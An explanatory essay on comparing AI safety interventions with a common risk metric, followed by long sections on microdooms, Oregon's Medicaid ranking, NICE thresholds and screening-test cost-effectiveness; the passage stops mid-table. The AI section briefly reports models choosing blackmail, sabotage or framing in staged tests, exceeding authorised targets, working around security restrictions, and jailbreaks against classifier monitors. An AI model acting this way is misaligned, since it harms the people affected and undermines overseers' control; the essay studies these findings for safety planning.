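# Can one risk metric compare AI safety interventions of different kinds?

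## The question and the parts of a risk metric

A risk metric is a number that expresses how much harm to expect, or how likely a stated bad outcome is, over a stated period. Hospitals, nuclear regulators and chemical companies have long used such numbers to choose between safety measures that have little in common, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar choices. Suppose a company is about to release a model and can afford one more safety measure. It could retrain the model, improve the system that monitors its use, restrict who may use its riskier abilities, or pay for more tests. The people proposing each option can usually cite a number in its favour. But the four numbers are in different units, so a manager can learn very little from them about which option would prevent the most harm.

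Real developers choose from a much longer list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) lists 831 mitigations drawn from 13 documents, and defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. "Intervention" has the same meaning here. The mitigations range from formal hazard analysis to better checks when an organisation buys a generative AI system. Many are not linked to a particular risk, and a risk metric needs a stated harm to measure.

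### Four kinds of intervention

Training changes the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes training that limits what a model can do, such as filtering dangerous material out of its training data, from training that shapes how it behaves, such as teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The usual unit is a failure rate, the share of test cases in which the trained model still does the wrong thing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed an Anthropic model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model took the bad option 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about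 its values lowered the rate to about 3%.

Monitoring tracks how people use a model, or what the model does, without changing it, so that a person or another program can intervene. Its usual unit is the share of misuse caught. Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen a model's exchanges with users, against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The unit varies even within monitoring. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the successor system, reports one result as 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per jailbreaking attempt than an alternative design. Converting that figure into a success rate would require more information.

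Access controls determine who can use a model and which of its abilities they can reach. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. It gave the general public Fable 5, which has safeguards that pass some queries to a less capable model, and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted. OpenAI likewise planned to give only a group of testers early access to the advanced cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model. The natural unit for access controls is the number and type of users admitted. That barely measures safety, because it does not show how many attackers the policy kept out or what they did instead.

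An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and its unit is a score. One OpenAI evaluation tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The test measured this difference but did not cause it. An evaluation lowers risk only if somebody acts on the result, such as by retraining the model or delaying its release. Perhaps for this reason, the Frontier Model Forum treats effectiveness assessments separately from mitigations, whereas the MIT researchers count testing and auditing as a mitigation and found it the most common subcategory, with 127 entries. The company with one measure left to buy has to consider evaluations alongside its other options because they come out of the same budget.

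Developers often adopt all four at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one helped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked around security restrictions during limited internal use. The company paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI did not give a rate for the improvement or separate the monitor's effect from that of the additional training.

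The company cannot use the two clearest figures to compare how much good the interventions do. Training cut bad choices from 22% to about 3%, a fall of 19 percentage points, and the classifiers cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, a fall of nearly 82 points. This does not mean the classifiers do four times as much good, because the first figure is a percentage of staged dilemmas and the second is a percentage of jailbreak attempts. Neither figure includes how often such events occur in real use or how much damage follows. The failure rate may not even be a reliable guide to the model's own behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test lowered the measured rate without lowering misalignment on other, held-out measures. Two training methods could therefore reach the same 3% and leave quite different risks.

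### Expected harm, baselines and what a measure adds

Safety standards define the level of risk as some combination of the severity of harm and its likelihood, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The simplest combination is a product:

**expected harm = frequency of attempts or triggering events × probability that one leads to harm × size of the harm**

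If there are 500 serious attempts at misuse a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success kills three people, the expected harm is 500 × 0.02 × 3 = 30 deaths a year. If a model can cause harm in several ways, the total expected harm is the sum of such products, one for each way.

The two published figures cover only the middle factor of the formula, the probability, and they belong to different products in the sum. Suppose there are 100 real situations a year that resemble the staged dilemmas and 100 real jailbreak attempts, and the test results carry over exactly. Training then prevents 19 misaligned actions and the classifiers prevent about 82 jailbreaks. If a misaligned action costs $1 million and a jailbreak $100,000, training averts $19 million of harm and the classifiers about $8 million. If the two costs are swapped, training averts $1.9 million and the classifiers about $82 million.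 The published percentages are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which intervention averts more harm.

An intervention's effect must also be measured against a baseline, which is the starting situation, including safeguards already in place. In the example of 30 deaths, suppose a monitor halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, and an access control blocks 60% of the attempts.

| Safeguards | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
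|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 2% | 3 | 30 |
| Baseline and monitor | 500 | 1% | 3 | 15 |
| Baseline and access control | 200 | 2% | 3 | 12 |
| Baseline and both | 200 | 1% | 3 | 6 |

The marginal contribution of a measure is the fall in risk from adding it to those already in place. For the monitor, it is 15 deaths a year if the company starts from the baseline, but only 6 if the access control is already running. The monitor works equally well in both cases, but the access control leaves less risk for it to remove. The last row assumes that the two measures work independently, which real safeguards often do not. The six deaths a year that remain with both measures in place are the residual risk. A company might pick the better of two measures and still find the residual risk too high to release the model.

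Published results depend on the baseline in this way. Anthropic's figure of 86% is the risk left after earlier training, since the model on its own blocked 14% of the jailbreaks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of whether an OpenAI model would help with biological misuse, gives a clearer example. With the system-level classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Measured without classifiers, the update fixed the problem almost completely. But the variants with full production safeguards had refused the requests all along, so on this benchmark the update added nothing measurable to the full system. The update may still be worth having in case the classifiers fail, but the benchmark does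 not measure how likely that is.

### What "one metric" could mean

People who ask for a single metric may want any of three things, and they need different amounts of evidence.

The least demanding use of a risk metric is to rank options from best to worst, which a score can do without any estimate of harm. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI models on 13 aspects of behaviour, grouped the aspects into motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three group scores together. Across the models, the product had a correlation of 0.84 with how often each model failed in simulated scenarios. That is good evidence that the score ranks models sensibly, at least in simulations of this kind. But halving the score would not necessarily halve the harm, and a given score does not correspond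 to any number of deaths or dollars.

A metric could also state an amount of risk averted, such as 15 deaths a year. Unlike ranks, amounts can be added up and compared with a limit on acceptable risk. A third kind of metric states the amount averted per dollar. In the example, suppose the access control costs $6 million a year and the monitor $3 million. Relative to the baseline, the access control averts more deaths (18 against 15), but the monitor averts more per million dollars (5 against 3). Which figure should decide depends on how the $3 million saved by choosing the monitor would be used. If it would avert more than three deaths elsewhere, the company should buy the monitor. If it would avert none, the access control is better, despite its lower ratio. The dollar figure for each option should also include the burden on harmless users. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable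 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests, and that its newer classifiers add about 1% to computing costs.

An amount needs a unit, and every candidate leaves something out. Deaths are easy to understand but omit injuries, theft and loss of privacy. Dollars can cover all of these if someone is willing to put a price on a life. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which health economists use, count years of life and weight each by the patient's state of health. Nuclear engineers often use the frequency of a specified accident, which omits how many people it would hurt. The probability of human extinction covers the largest harm but excludes the benefit of preventing a million frauds.

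A common unit does not remove the problem with averages either. A certain loss of 30 lives a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 30,000 have the same expected harm, but few governments would treat them alike. Ziosi and colleagues note that, under risk-management standards, different risks should be on comparable scales but need not each have a single value. They also warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across domains and decisions about resources, the two uses the company in the example intends. By their account, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts anything from a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros to a label such as "moderate", though a label could support a ranking at most.

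### The microdoom

Some people who compare careers and donations in AI safety already use a common unit, the microdoom. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The unit measures absolute changes in probability, so a fall in risk from 20% to 19% is 10,000 microdooms, and so is a fall from 70% to 69%. With 8 billion people alive, one microdoom corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths, if the catastrophe kills everyone and future generations do not count. Its dollar value depends on the value placed on a life. At $5,000 a life, roughly what the most cost-effective global health charities spend to save one, averting a microdoom is worth $40 million. At about $10 million a life, the value United States agencies use when they set safety policy, it is worth $80 billion.

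One estimate in this unit, posted on an online forum by someone who called the underlying models extremely naive, is that an additional career in AI safety averts 49 microdooms. It has three inputs: 350 people now work in the field, an ideal workforce would be 100,000, and growth from nobody to that ideal would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. It also assumes diminishing returns, so that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. A curve that starts from zero reproduces the answer:

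**risk reduction from n people = 0.20 × ln(1 + n) / ln(100,001)**

Going from 350 people to 351 adds 0.20 × (ln 352 − ln 351) / ln 100,001. The bracket is about 0.002845 and the divisor is about 11.51, which gives 0.0000494, or 49 microdooms.

The size of the ideal workforce has little effect on the result, although it looks like the wildest of the three guesses. If it is raised a hundredfold, to 10 million, the answer falls only to 35 microdooms. The result is, however, proportional to the assumed 20-point fall in risk. With a fall of 2 points the added career averts 4.9 microdooms, and with 0.2 points about half of one. If safety research on balance speeds up dangerous development, as some critics believe, the assumed fall is negative and so is the answer. The same curve also implies that the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, which nobody has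 measured. The logarithms therefore contribute rather little to the estimate, which is mostly the assumption about the whole field's effect, divided into one-person shares.

The same author tried other models, and the results show how easily figures in the same unit can measure different quantities. If risk falls linearly by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms. If the present 350 have together lowered risk by 10 points, the mean is 286 microdooms each, though the median is 31 in a model where a tenth of the people do most of the good. The figure of 286 is an average over people already at work, but someone choosing a career or a grant needs the marginal contribution of one more person.

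Defenders of the unit can accept most of this. They value it because it brings disagreements into the open. A reader who finds 20 points absurd can put in 2 and see how the result changes. Two people who expect 10^20 and 10^40 future human beings will never agree on the value of preventing extinction, but they can still compare two projects in microdooms, which do not depend on the size of the future population. This is an advantage over simply calling some kind of work "important", although it does not extend to every dispute. A microdoom is a share of total risk, with no period attached. Two people may agree on how far a project lowers the risk over the next ten years and still credit it with very different numbers of microdooms, because one expects the danger to pass after that decade and the other expects it to last for centuries, with many later chances for catastrophe. To compare their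 estimates, they would also have to state the period.

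## Oregon's ranking of medical treatments by cost-effectiveness

Unlike the microdoom, the QALY includes time. An economist multiplies the years a person spends in each state of health by a weight between 0 (death) and 1 (full health), and adds up the results. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised the United States Congress, gave an example in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992). A group of people die at an average age of 71.6, after 65.2 years in good health, 4.5 years with a disability that does not keep them in bed (weight 0.59) and 1.9 years in bed (weight 0.34). Their total is 65.2 + 2.7 + 0.6 = 68.5 QALYs per person, which is 3.1 fewer than if they had spent all 71.6 years in good health. Lengthening life and relieving pain both raise this total, so economists can use it to compare the two.

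Researchers get the weights by questioning people, using several methods. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living in some state of health for certain and taking a treatment that brings either full health or death. Someone who would take the treatment at an 80% chance of full health, but no lower, gives the state a weight of 0.8. In a time trade-off, the person decides how many years of life to give up to be healthy. Trading ten years in the state for eight healthy ones also gives a weight of 0.8. The easiest method is a rating scale, on which people mark each state between 0 and 100. OTA warned that the weights can vary widely with the method and with the description of the state.

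Economists then compare the additional cost of a treatment with its additional benefit over current care. The result is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

**(cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current treatment)**

Suppose the current treatment for a disease costs £2,000 and gives a patient 4 QALYs, while a new one costs £14,000 and gives 4.5. The new treatment costs £12,000 more and adds 0.5 QALYs, so the ratio is £24,000 per QALY. Dividing its whole cost by its whole benefit would give only about £3,100 per QALY, because that includes the four QALYs the patient could have had anyway for £2,000.

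### The draft of 1990

In 1987 Oregon's legislature moved money within Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, from organ transplants for a few patients to prenatal care for many. The debate that followed led to a law, passed in 1989, to extend Medicaid to every legal resident below the federal poverty level. To afford this, the state would cover fewer treatments. An 11-member Health Services Commission would rank them all, and the legislature would draw a line across the list where the money ran out. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reprinted OTA's main evaluation of the scheme, which describes the commission's first formula:

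**cost of treatment ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)**

Fifty volunteer groups of clinicians drew up about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment for it. For each pair, they estimated how likely a typical patient was, with and without treatment, to be dead, in full health, or in one of up to three states in between after five years. The weights came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians. The estimates for surgery on a chronically inflamed middle ear were as follows.

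| State after five years | Weight | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Limited recreation, trouble learning or remembering | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Full health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Average weight | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit is 0.241, the difference between the two averages. The surgery cost $1,500, and the commission assumed that the benefit would last 69 years, so the formula gives 1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69), or about $90 per QALY. This very low figure depends on generous assumptions. More than half of the net benefit (0.14 of the 0.241) comes from the clinicians' estimate that surgery cuts deaths within five years from 15% to 1%, a surprisingly large effect for an ear complaint. The commission also counted the effect estimated at five years in full for the rest of the patient's life.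 If the effect lasted only five years, the surgery would cost about $1,245 per QALY, 14 times as much.

The commission released its draft ranking in May 1990 and soon regretted it. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) notes that the draft ranked surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both of which can be fatal, at about the same level as dental caps for exposed tooth pulp. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) reported that treatments for thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked much higher than treatment for cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. The commission never sent the draft to the legislature. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, state employees who worked on the plan, explain that very cheap and effective treatments for minor conditions had ranked above moderately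 expensive, moderately effective treatments for very serious ones. They concluded that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

### Faulty data or a faulty principle?

Some experts blamed the data, which had many flaws. In *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, OTA compared the state's weights with those from an earlier California survey, which had supplied most of the questions. More than half of the weights agreed to within 20%, but three differed greatly. Having to use a walker or wheelchair took 0.373 off full health in Oregon and 0.060 in California. Being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else took off 0.560 in Oregon and 0.077 in California. Losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma took off only 0.114 in Oregon, compared with 0.407 in California.

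OTA thought the questionnaire was the likely explanation. Interviewers presented some health problems in combination, dropping one at a time, and the commission calculated the weight of each by subtraction. A problem that people rated on its own therefore got a much larger weight than one they rated on top of several others. With these weights, having to stay in a hospital or nursing home counted as a smaller loss (0.049) than wearing glasses (0.055), and losing consciousness counted for about half as much as being overweight or having acne (0.215). Also, 38% of respondents gave some logically inconsistent answers, such as rating a health problem above the best possible state of health.

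David Hadorn, who analysed the draft in 1991, argued that better data would not have fixed it. He attributed its failure to the "rule of rescue", a term the ethicist Albert Jonsen coined in 1986 for the feeling that we must save a person in imminent danger of death, whatever else the money could do. According to *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, Jonsen called this a compulsion "more instinctive than rational" but thought it would inevitably play a part in setting priorities. Baron and Ubel give an example in which the data are not in doubt. One treatment costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs, and another costs $10,000 and yields 1 QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so a ranking by that ratio ranks them equally. Many people would still want the second ranked higher, especially if it saves a life, even though $10,000 would give the first treatment to 100 people.

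One reply to Hadorn is to build people's concern for rescue into the weights. Someone may put a condition halfway between death and full health, at 0.5, and yet prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of the condition. By that preference, curing 100 people does no more good than saving 25, so the weight should be at least 0.75. Researchers can ask for such judgements directly, using a method called the person trade-off. This would move life-saving treatments up the list, but the weight would then describe how the public wants to share out care, which may differ from how bad the condition is for a patient.

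Baron and Ubel suspected that people choosing between options concentrate on the most prominent attribute, here the benefit to each patient, and neglect the cost. To test this, they asked 70 volunteers on the web to rate 16 treatments, from a $20 chickenpox vaccination to a $100,000 liver transplant, taking cost into account. They then showed each volunteer a ranking based on those ratings. Two-thirds wanted changes, and these people tended to move expensive treatments up, although the prices were still on the list. But the average correlation between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up was only 0.11, so this effect can hardly account for Oregon's trouble by itself.

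People may also overrate the severity of minor complaints. In earlier work that Baron and Ubel describe, people gave an average score of 92 out of 100 to life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand that caused mild pain about once a month. If we take that score literally, curing 12 or 13 people of such a cyst does as much good as keeping one person alive for the same time. This error would push cheap treatments for trivial conditions up a ranking, much as happened in Oregon.

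Part of the trouble was that the law required a list running "from the most important to the least important", whereas a cost-effectiveness ratio shows where the next dollar does the most good. An appendectomy and a dental cap can have the same ratio even though no one believes they matter equally. If the state can afford both, their order makes no difference to any patient. It would have been far more serious if the state had funded the cap but not the appendectomy.

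Hadorn was right, I think, about what a clean set of data would have achieved.

Correct weights would have removed the oddities about glasses and comas, but cheap cures for small problems would still have ranked above some expensive life-saving treatments, because even a small benefit has a high ratio of benefit to cost if the treatment is cheap enough.

### The list that Oregon adopted

The commission gave up the formula. It merged the treatments into 709 broader pairs, sorted these into 17 categories, and ranked the categories by its reading of public values. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, maternity care second, and infertility services fifteenth. Within each category, the commission ranked pairs by net benefit, without considering cost, and then went through the list line by line, moving pairs by hand. Its staff thought this last step had affected about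 a quarter of the pairs. In the evaluation that Terdal reprinted, OTA found that 53% of pairs had moved at least 25 lines and 24% at least 100. Net benefit had surprisingly little effect on the final order, despite all the work of measuring it. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 lines. Diagnostic tests were not on the list because Medicaid would pay for whatever was necessary to reach a diagnosis.

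Oregon needed federal permission because the federal government pays part of the cost of Medicaid. On 3 August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services refused because the ranking conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Officials found considerable evidence that the list was based on the assumption that a disabled person's life is worth less than other lives. They cited research showing that people without a disability underrate the quality of life of those who have it, and the commission's report acknowledged such a difference in the survey. Replacing the survey values with a constant 0.5 would have moved more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161. Officials also objected that Oregon would pay for liver transplants for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it.

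The formula ranked treatments, not patients, so it would not have denied a wheelchair user an appendectomy, but it did assign less value to treatments that leave survivors disabled. Suppose an operation gives people ten more years of life. A survivor who recovers fully gains 10 QALYs, and one who needs a wheelchair gains 6.3 with Oregon's weight or 9.4 with California's. More accurate weights can reduce this difference, but only a weight of 1 would eliminate it, and then a treatment that enabled wheelchair users to walk again would have no measured benefit. Raising the weight to value prolonging disabled people's lives more fairly also lowers the measured value of curing their disability, because the same weight determines both.

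Oregon removed the survey results and tried again. According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal lawyers would accept only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, so the commissioners had to rely more on their own judgement. The federal government authorised the list in 1994. The plan covered more than 1.5 million people over the next 13 years, but the line itself saved little money. An actuary estimated that covering the treatments above it cost about 90% as much as covering the whole list, because much of the expensive care ranked high.

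In 2006 the commission replaced the ranking method with a points score. It multiplied a category weight, from 100 for maternity care down to 1 for inconsequential care, by points for the condition's effects, the effectiveness of treatment and the need for it. It used cost only to break ties. By 2026 the list had 641 lines, and the state funded 470 of them. Federal regulators now require Oregon to stop using the funding cutoff to decide coverage by 1 January 2027, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026). The list will remain as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary. The state expects the additional services to raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7%.

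### Comparing vaccines with toxin controls

While Oregon was struggling to rank medical treatments, Tengs and colleagues compared medicine with road safety and pollution control in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They collected published economic analyses of 587 interventions in the United States (the match with Oregon's line 587 is a coincidence) and calculated the net cost of each per year of life saved. Where they could, they revised the published figures to follow the same definitions.

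The median intervention cost $42,000 per life-year. The median was $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for measures to reduce injuries, and $2.8 million for controls on toxins. Some interventions, including certain childhood vaccinations, saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per life-year.

Tengs and colleagues could make the comparison because they counted only years of life. They needed no survey to compare how bad it is to need a wheelchair or have a headache, so they avoided Oregon's worst data problems and the disability objection to its weights. But a year in severe pain counts the same as a year in good health, and non-fatal injuries do not count. Toxin controls may also prevent non-fatal illness and protect wildlife, so their ratios may make them look less cost-effective than they are.

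Even so, the medical and toxin medians differ by a factor of nearly 150, which is too large to dismiss easily. Oregon's wheelchair weights differed from California's by a factor of six or seven. An error like Oregon's could reorder treatments with similar ratios, but it would not come close to reversing the order of these two groups. However, estimates of deaths from low exposure to chemicals can be wrong by a much larger factor. A median is also a poor guide to any particular measure, so a cheap toxin control may well be more cost-effective than an expensive operation.

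In a follow-up study, Tengs and colleagues estimated how many more years of life the United States could save by spending its money differently. They looked at 185 interventions that cost the country $21.4 billion a year, according to Tengs's summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis. This spending saved about 592,000 years of life. The same sum, spent on the most cost-effective interventions, could have saved 1,230,000, which Tengs and colleagues equated with saving about 60,000 more lives a year. One of the less cost-effective interventions, controlling radioactive emissions at plants that refine phosphorus, cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million per life-year.

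These figures show how many more lives the same money could have saved if spent differently, but nobody was in a position to reallocate it. The owners of a phosphorus plant pay for its filters, and if regulators dropped the requirement, they would not send the money to a vaccination clinic. An AI company can move money among its own safety measures, so its task is easier in this respect.

### Britain's price for a QALY

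The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new treatments, still uses the incremental ratio that Oregon abandoned. It evaluates about 70 treatments a year and recommends 91% of them. For more than two decades, its committees compared each ratio with a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes*, a treatment below £20,000 was considered good value and one above £30,000 normally was not. Between those figures, committees also considered how uncertain the evidence was and how innovative the drug was.

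On 1 December 2025, NICE (2025) announced that the government would raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000, and the new figures took effect in April 2026. The imaginary treatment at £24,000 per QALY would once have depended on those other considerations, but it now falls below the range, though its benefit to patients is unchanged. The rise was part of a trade deal in which Britain agreed to spend more on medicines in return for tariff-free pharmaceutical exports to the United States for at least three years. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* welcomes the rise but argues for a more transparent and systematic way of setting the figure. The method matters because spending £35,000 on a drug that yields only one QALY leaves patients as a whole worse off if the same money would buy more than one elsewhere in the NHS.

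NICE can also accept higher prices for treatments that target the most severe diseases or reduce health inequalities, as it did with a gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease. For some cures it values future costs and benefits differently, which allows prices about 10% higher on average. For ultra-rare diseases the range is £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, up to ten times the usual price, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients. Many of these allowances have a stated price, which makes them easier to inspect and dispute than the judgements of Oregon's commissioners. The commissioners moved treatments up and down a list, and it was difficult to see how much weight they had given to each consideration.

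The 2025 increase introduced another difference because it applies only to medicines and other technologies that go through NICE's technology appraisals. The government has yet to decide whether to extend it to the rest of NICE's guidance. For now, NICE can justify spending more on a QALY from a new drug than on one from a change in clinical guidelines, even when the same patient would benefit.

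## How medicine values a screening test

Oregon left diagnostic tests off its list, so the commission did not have to decide what benefit to count in a test's cost-effectiveness ratio. A test does not cure anyone itself, so analysts usually credit it with the benefit of whatever doctors do differently because of it. If a scan leads a surgeon to remove a tumour a year earlier, the additional life counts as the scan's benefit. The scan has no benefit if the surgeon would have operated on the same day anyway.

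### From accuracy to outcome

In 1991, Fryback and Thornbury described the steps from a test to its benefit as a hierarchy of six levels, originally for medical imaging. *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing*, a guide to measuring the usefulness of DNA tests, phrases the lower levels as plain questions, and the remaining levels can be phrased the same way.

| Level | Question | Example: a lung scan |
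|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | Does the test measure what it is meant to measure? | Is a small lump visible in the image? |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does the result separate people who have the disease from people who do not? | How many cancers does the scan miss, and how many false alarms does it raise? |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the result change the doctor's estimate of the chance of disease? | Does the doctor now suspect cancer? |
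| 4. Therapy | Does it change the treatment? | Does a surgeon operate who otherwise would have waited? |
| 5. Patient outcome | Is the patient better off? | Does the patient live longer? |
| 6. Society | Is the benefit worth the cost to everyone? | What does a QALY gained by scanning cost? |

According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious diseases, Fryback and Thornbury held that each level is necessary and none sufficient. An image has to be sharp to help a patient, but sharpness alone may not be enough. *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a joint statement by six radiology societies, says that value to patients begins only at level 4, but acknowledges that much of the research on diagnostic imaging stops at levels 1 and 2. It compares two scans: an excellent MRI of a 42-year-old who has had ordinary back pain for two weeks, and an average head CT of a young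 painter who has fallen off a ladder. The MRI may be the better image and still do less good, presumably because the patient will get much the same treatment whatever it shows.

Level 2 has two standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Neither depends on what anyone does next. The value of information does, because it is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision:

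**value of a test = best expected outcome with the result − best expected outcome without it**

The first term averages over the possible results, with the doctor choosing the best response to each. If 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, take a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, it flags 90 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Treatment gives a sick patient 5 QALYs, but its side effects harm a healthy one, so the test's value depends on the size of that harm.

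| Harm to each healthy patient treated | Treat nobody | Treat everybody | Treat only those who test positive | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 QALY | 0 | −400 | 360 | 360 QALYs |
| 0.01 QALY | 0 | 491 | 449 | 0 |
| 6 QALYs | 0 | −4,900 | −90 | 0 |

The test is equally accurate in all three rows. When the treatment is nearly harmless, doctors do best to treat everybody, including those who test negative. When it is very harmful, they should treat nobody, because half of the positives are false. The result wouldn't change the best decision in either case, so the test is worth nothing, even before subtracting its price. The value in this calculation never falls below zero, because a doctor can always ignore a result. In practice, doctors and patients find alarming results hard to ignore, so a test can do net harm.

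### Scanning smokers for lung cancer

The clearest way to find out whether a test helps is to give it to some people and not to others, and count deaths. The US National Cancer Institute began such a study, the National Lung Screening Trial, in September 2002. Kramer, Berg and colleagues (2011), in *Lung cancer screening with low-dose helical CT*, call it the first large randomised trial to show that screening reduces deaths from lung cancer. It enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years (a pack a day for 30 years, or the equivalent) and who still smoked or had quit within the previous 15 years. According to *To Screen or not to Screen*, 26,722 people were assigned to have a low-dose CT scan every year for three years, and 26,732 a chest X-ray.

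*Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* reports that after a median of 6.5 years, lung cancer had killed 356 people in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group. That is a relative reduction of 20% (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 26.7%). The absolute risk fell by only about 0.31 percentage points, from roughly 1.7% to 1.4%. Dividing 1 by that fall gives the number of people who must be screened to avert one death, 320. This published figure leaves out people who never had a scan, and including everyone enrolled gives about 308. Estimates for mammography range from 465 to 601 women per life saved.

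Because the trial assigned tests at random, the investigators did not need to measure levels 3 and 4 separately. The 87 fewer deaths reflect everything that followed from the scans, including the cancers that doctors misread and the operations that patients declined. Doctors also diagnosed more cancers in the CT group (1,060, compared with 941 in the X-ray group), but an additional diagnosis is not a benefit in itself, and some of those 119 extra tumours may have grown too slowly ever to do harm.

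Longer follow-up left the main result almost unchanged. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that the number screened per death averted was 303 after 12.3 years. NELSON, a European trial, found a 24% reduction in lung-cancer deaths over ten years. The evidence on deaths from all causes is weaker. The American trial at first showed a 6.7% reduction, but *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening* notes that it was no longer statistically significant after longer follow-up.

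The screening that averts these deaths also produces many false alarms. In the trial's main results, about 24% of the CT scans were positive, and about 96% of those positives were not cancer. Averting one death means scanning 320 people three times each, which produces more than 200 false alarms. Most of them lead only to another scan, but a few lead to a biopsy or an operation on someone who has no cancer. Because only about one scan in a hundred found a real cancer, false positives far outnumbered true positives even with a specificity of roughly 77%.

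An economist can express all of this as a cost per QALY, the same ratio used for an operation or a drug. One estimate, cited in *Research Progress on Lung Cancer Screening*, is that CT screening costs $1,631 more per person than no screening and adds 0.0201 QALYs, or about $81,000 per QALY. The gain averages about a week of full health per person, but most people gain nothing and a few gain years.

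A test has no single cost per QALY, even at a fixed price and accuracy, because the ratio also depends on who is screened. It was $152,000 per QALY for people aged 55 to 59, $48,000 for those aged 60 to 64, $54,000 for those aged 65 to 69, and $117,000 for those aged 70 to 74. Presumably the youngest group has fewer cancers to find and the oldest has fewer years to gain. De Nijs, ten Haaf and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Lung Cancer CT Screening Strategy*, simulated 1,080 ways to run a Dutch programme and found screening cost-effective overall, but more efficient if doctors invite people according to their calculated risk instead of their pack-years alone.

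### The sixth stool test

The American trial offered three scans as a package, so it cannot show how much the third one helped. Neuhauser and Lewicki raised a similar question in 1975 in *What Do We Gain from the Sixth Stool Guaiac?* The guaiac test detects hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of colon cancer. Eddy explains in *Screening for Colon Cancer* (1981) that doctors took two samples a day for three days because tumours bleed on and off and the blood mixes unevenly in the stool. The American Cancer Society recommended all six tests.

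Neuhauser and Lewicki considered 10,000 people, 72 of whom had colon cancer. They assumed that one stool test detects 11 cancers in 12 and that the tests are independent, so a cancer missed by one test still has an 11 in 12 chance of detection by the next. Anyone who tests positive has an X-ray of the bowel and takes no more stool tests, which makes each round cheaper than the last. Baker (1999) reworks their tables in a university lecture, *Cost-effectiveness analysis*.

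| Test | Cancers added by this test | Cost of this test | Average cost per cancer so far | Cost per cancer added |
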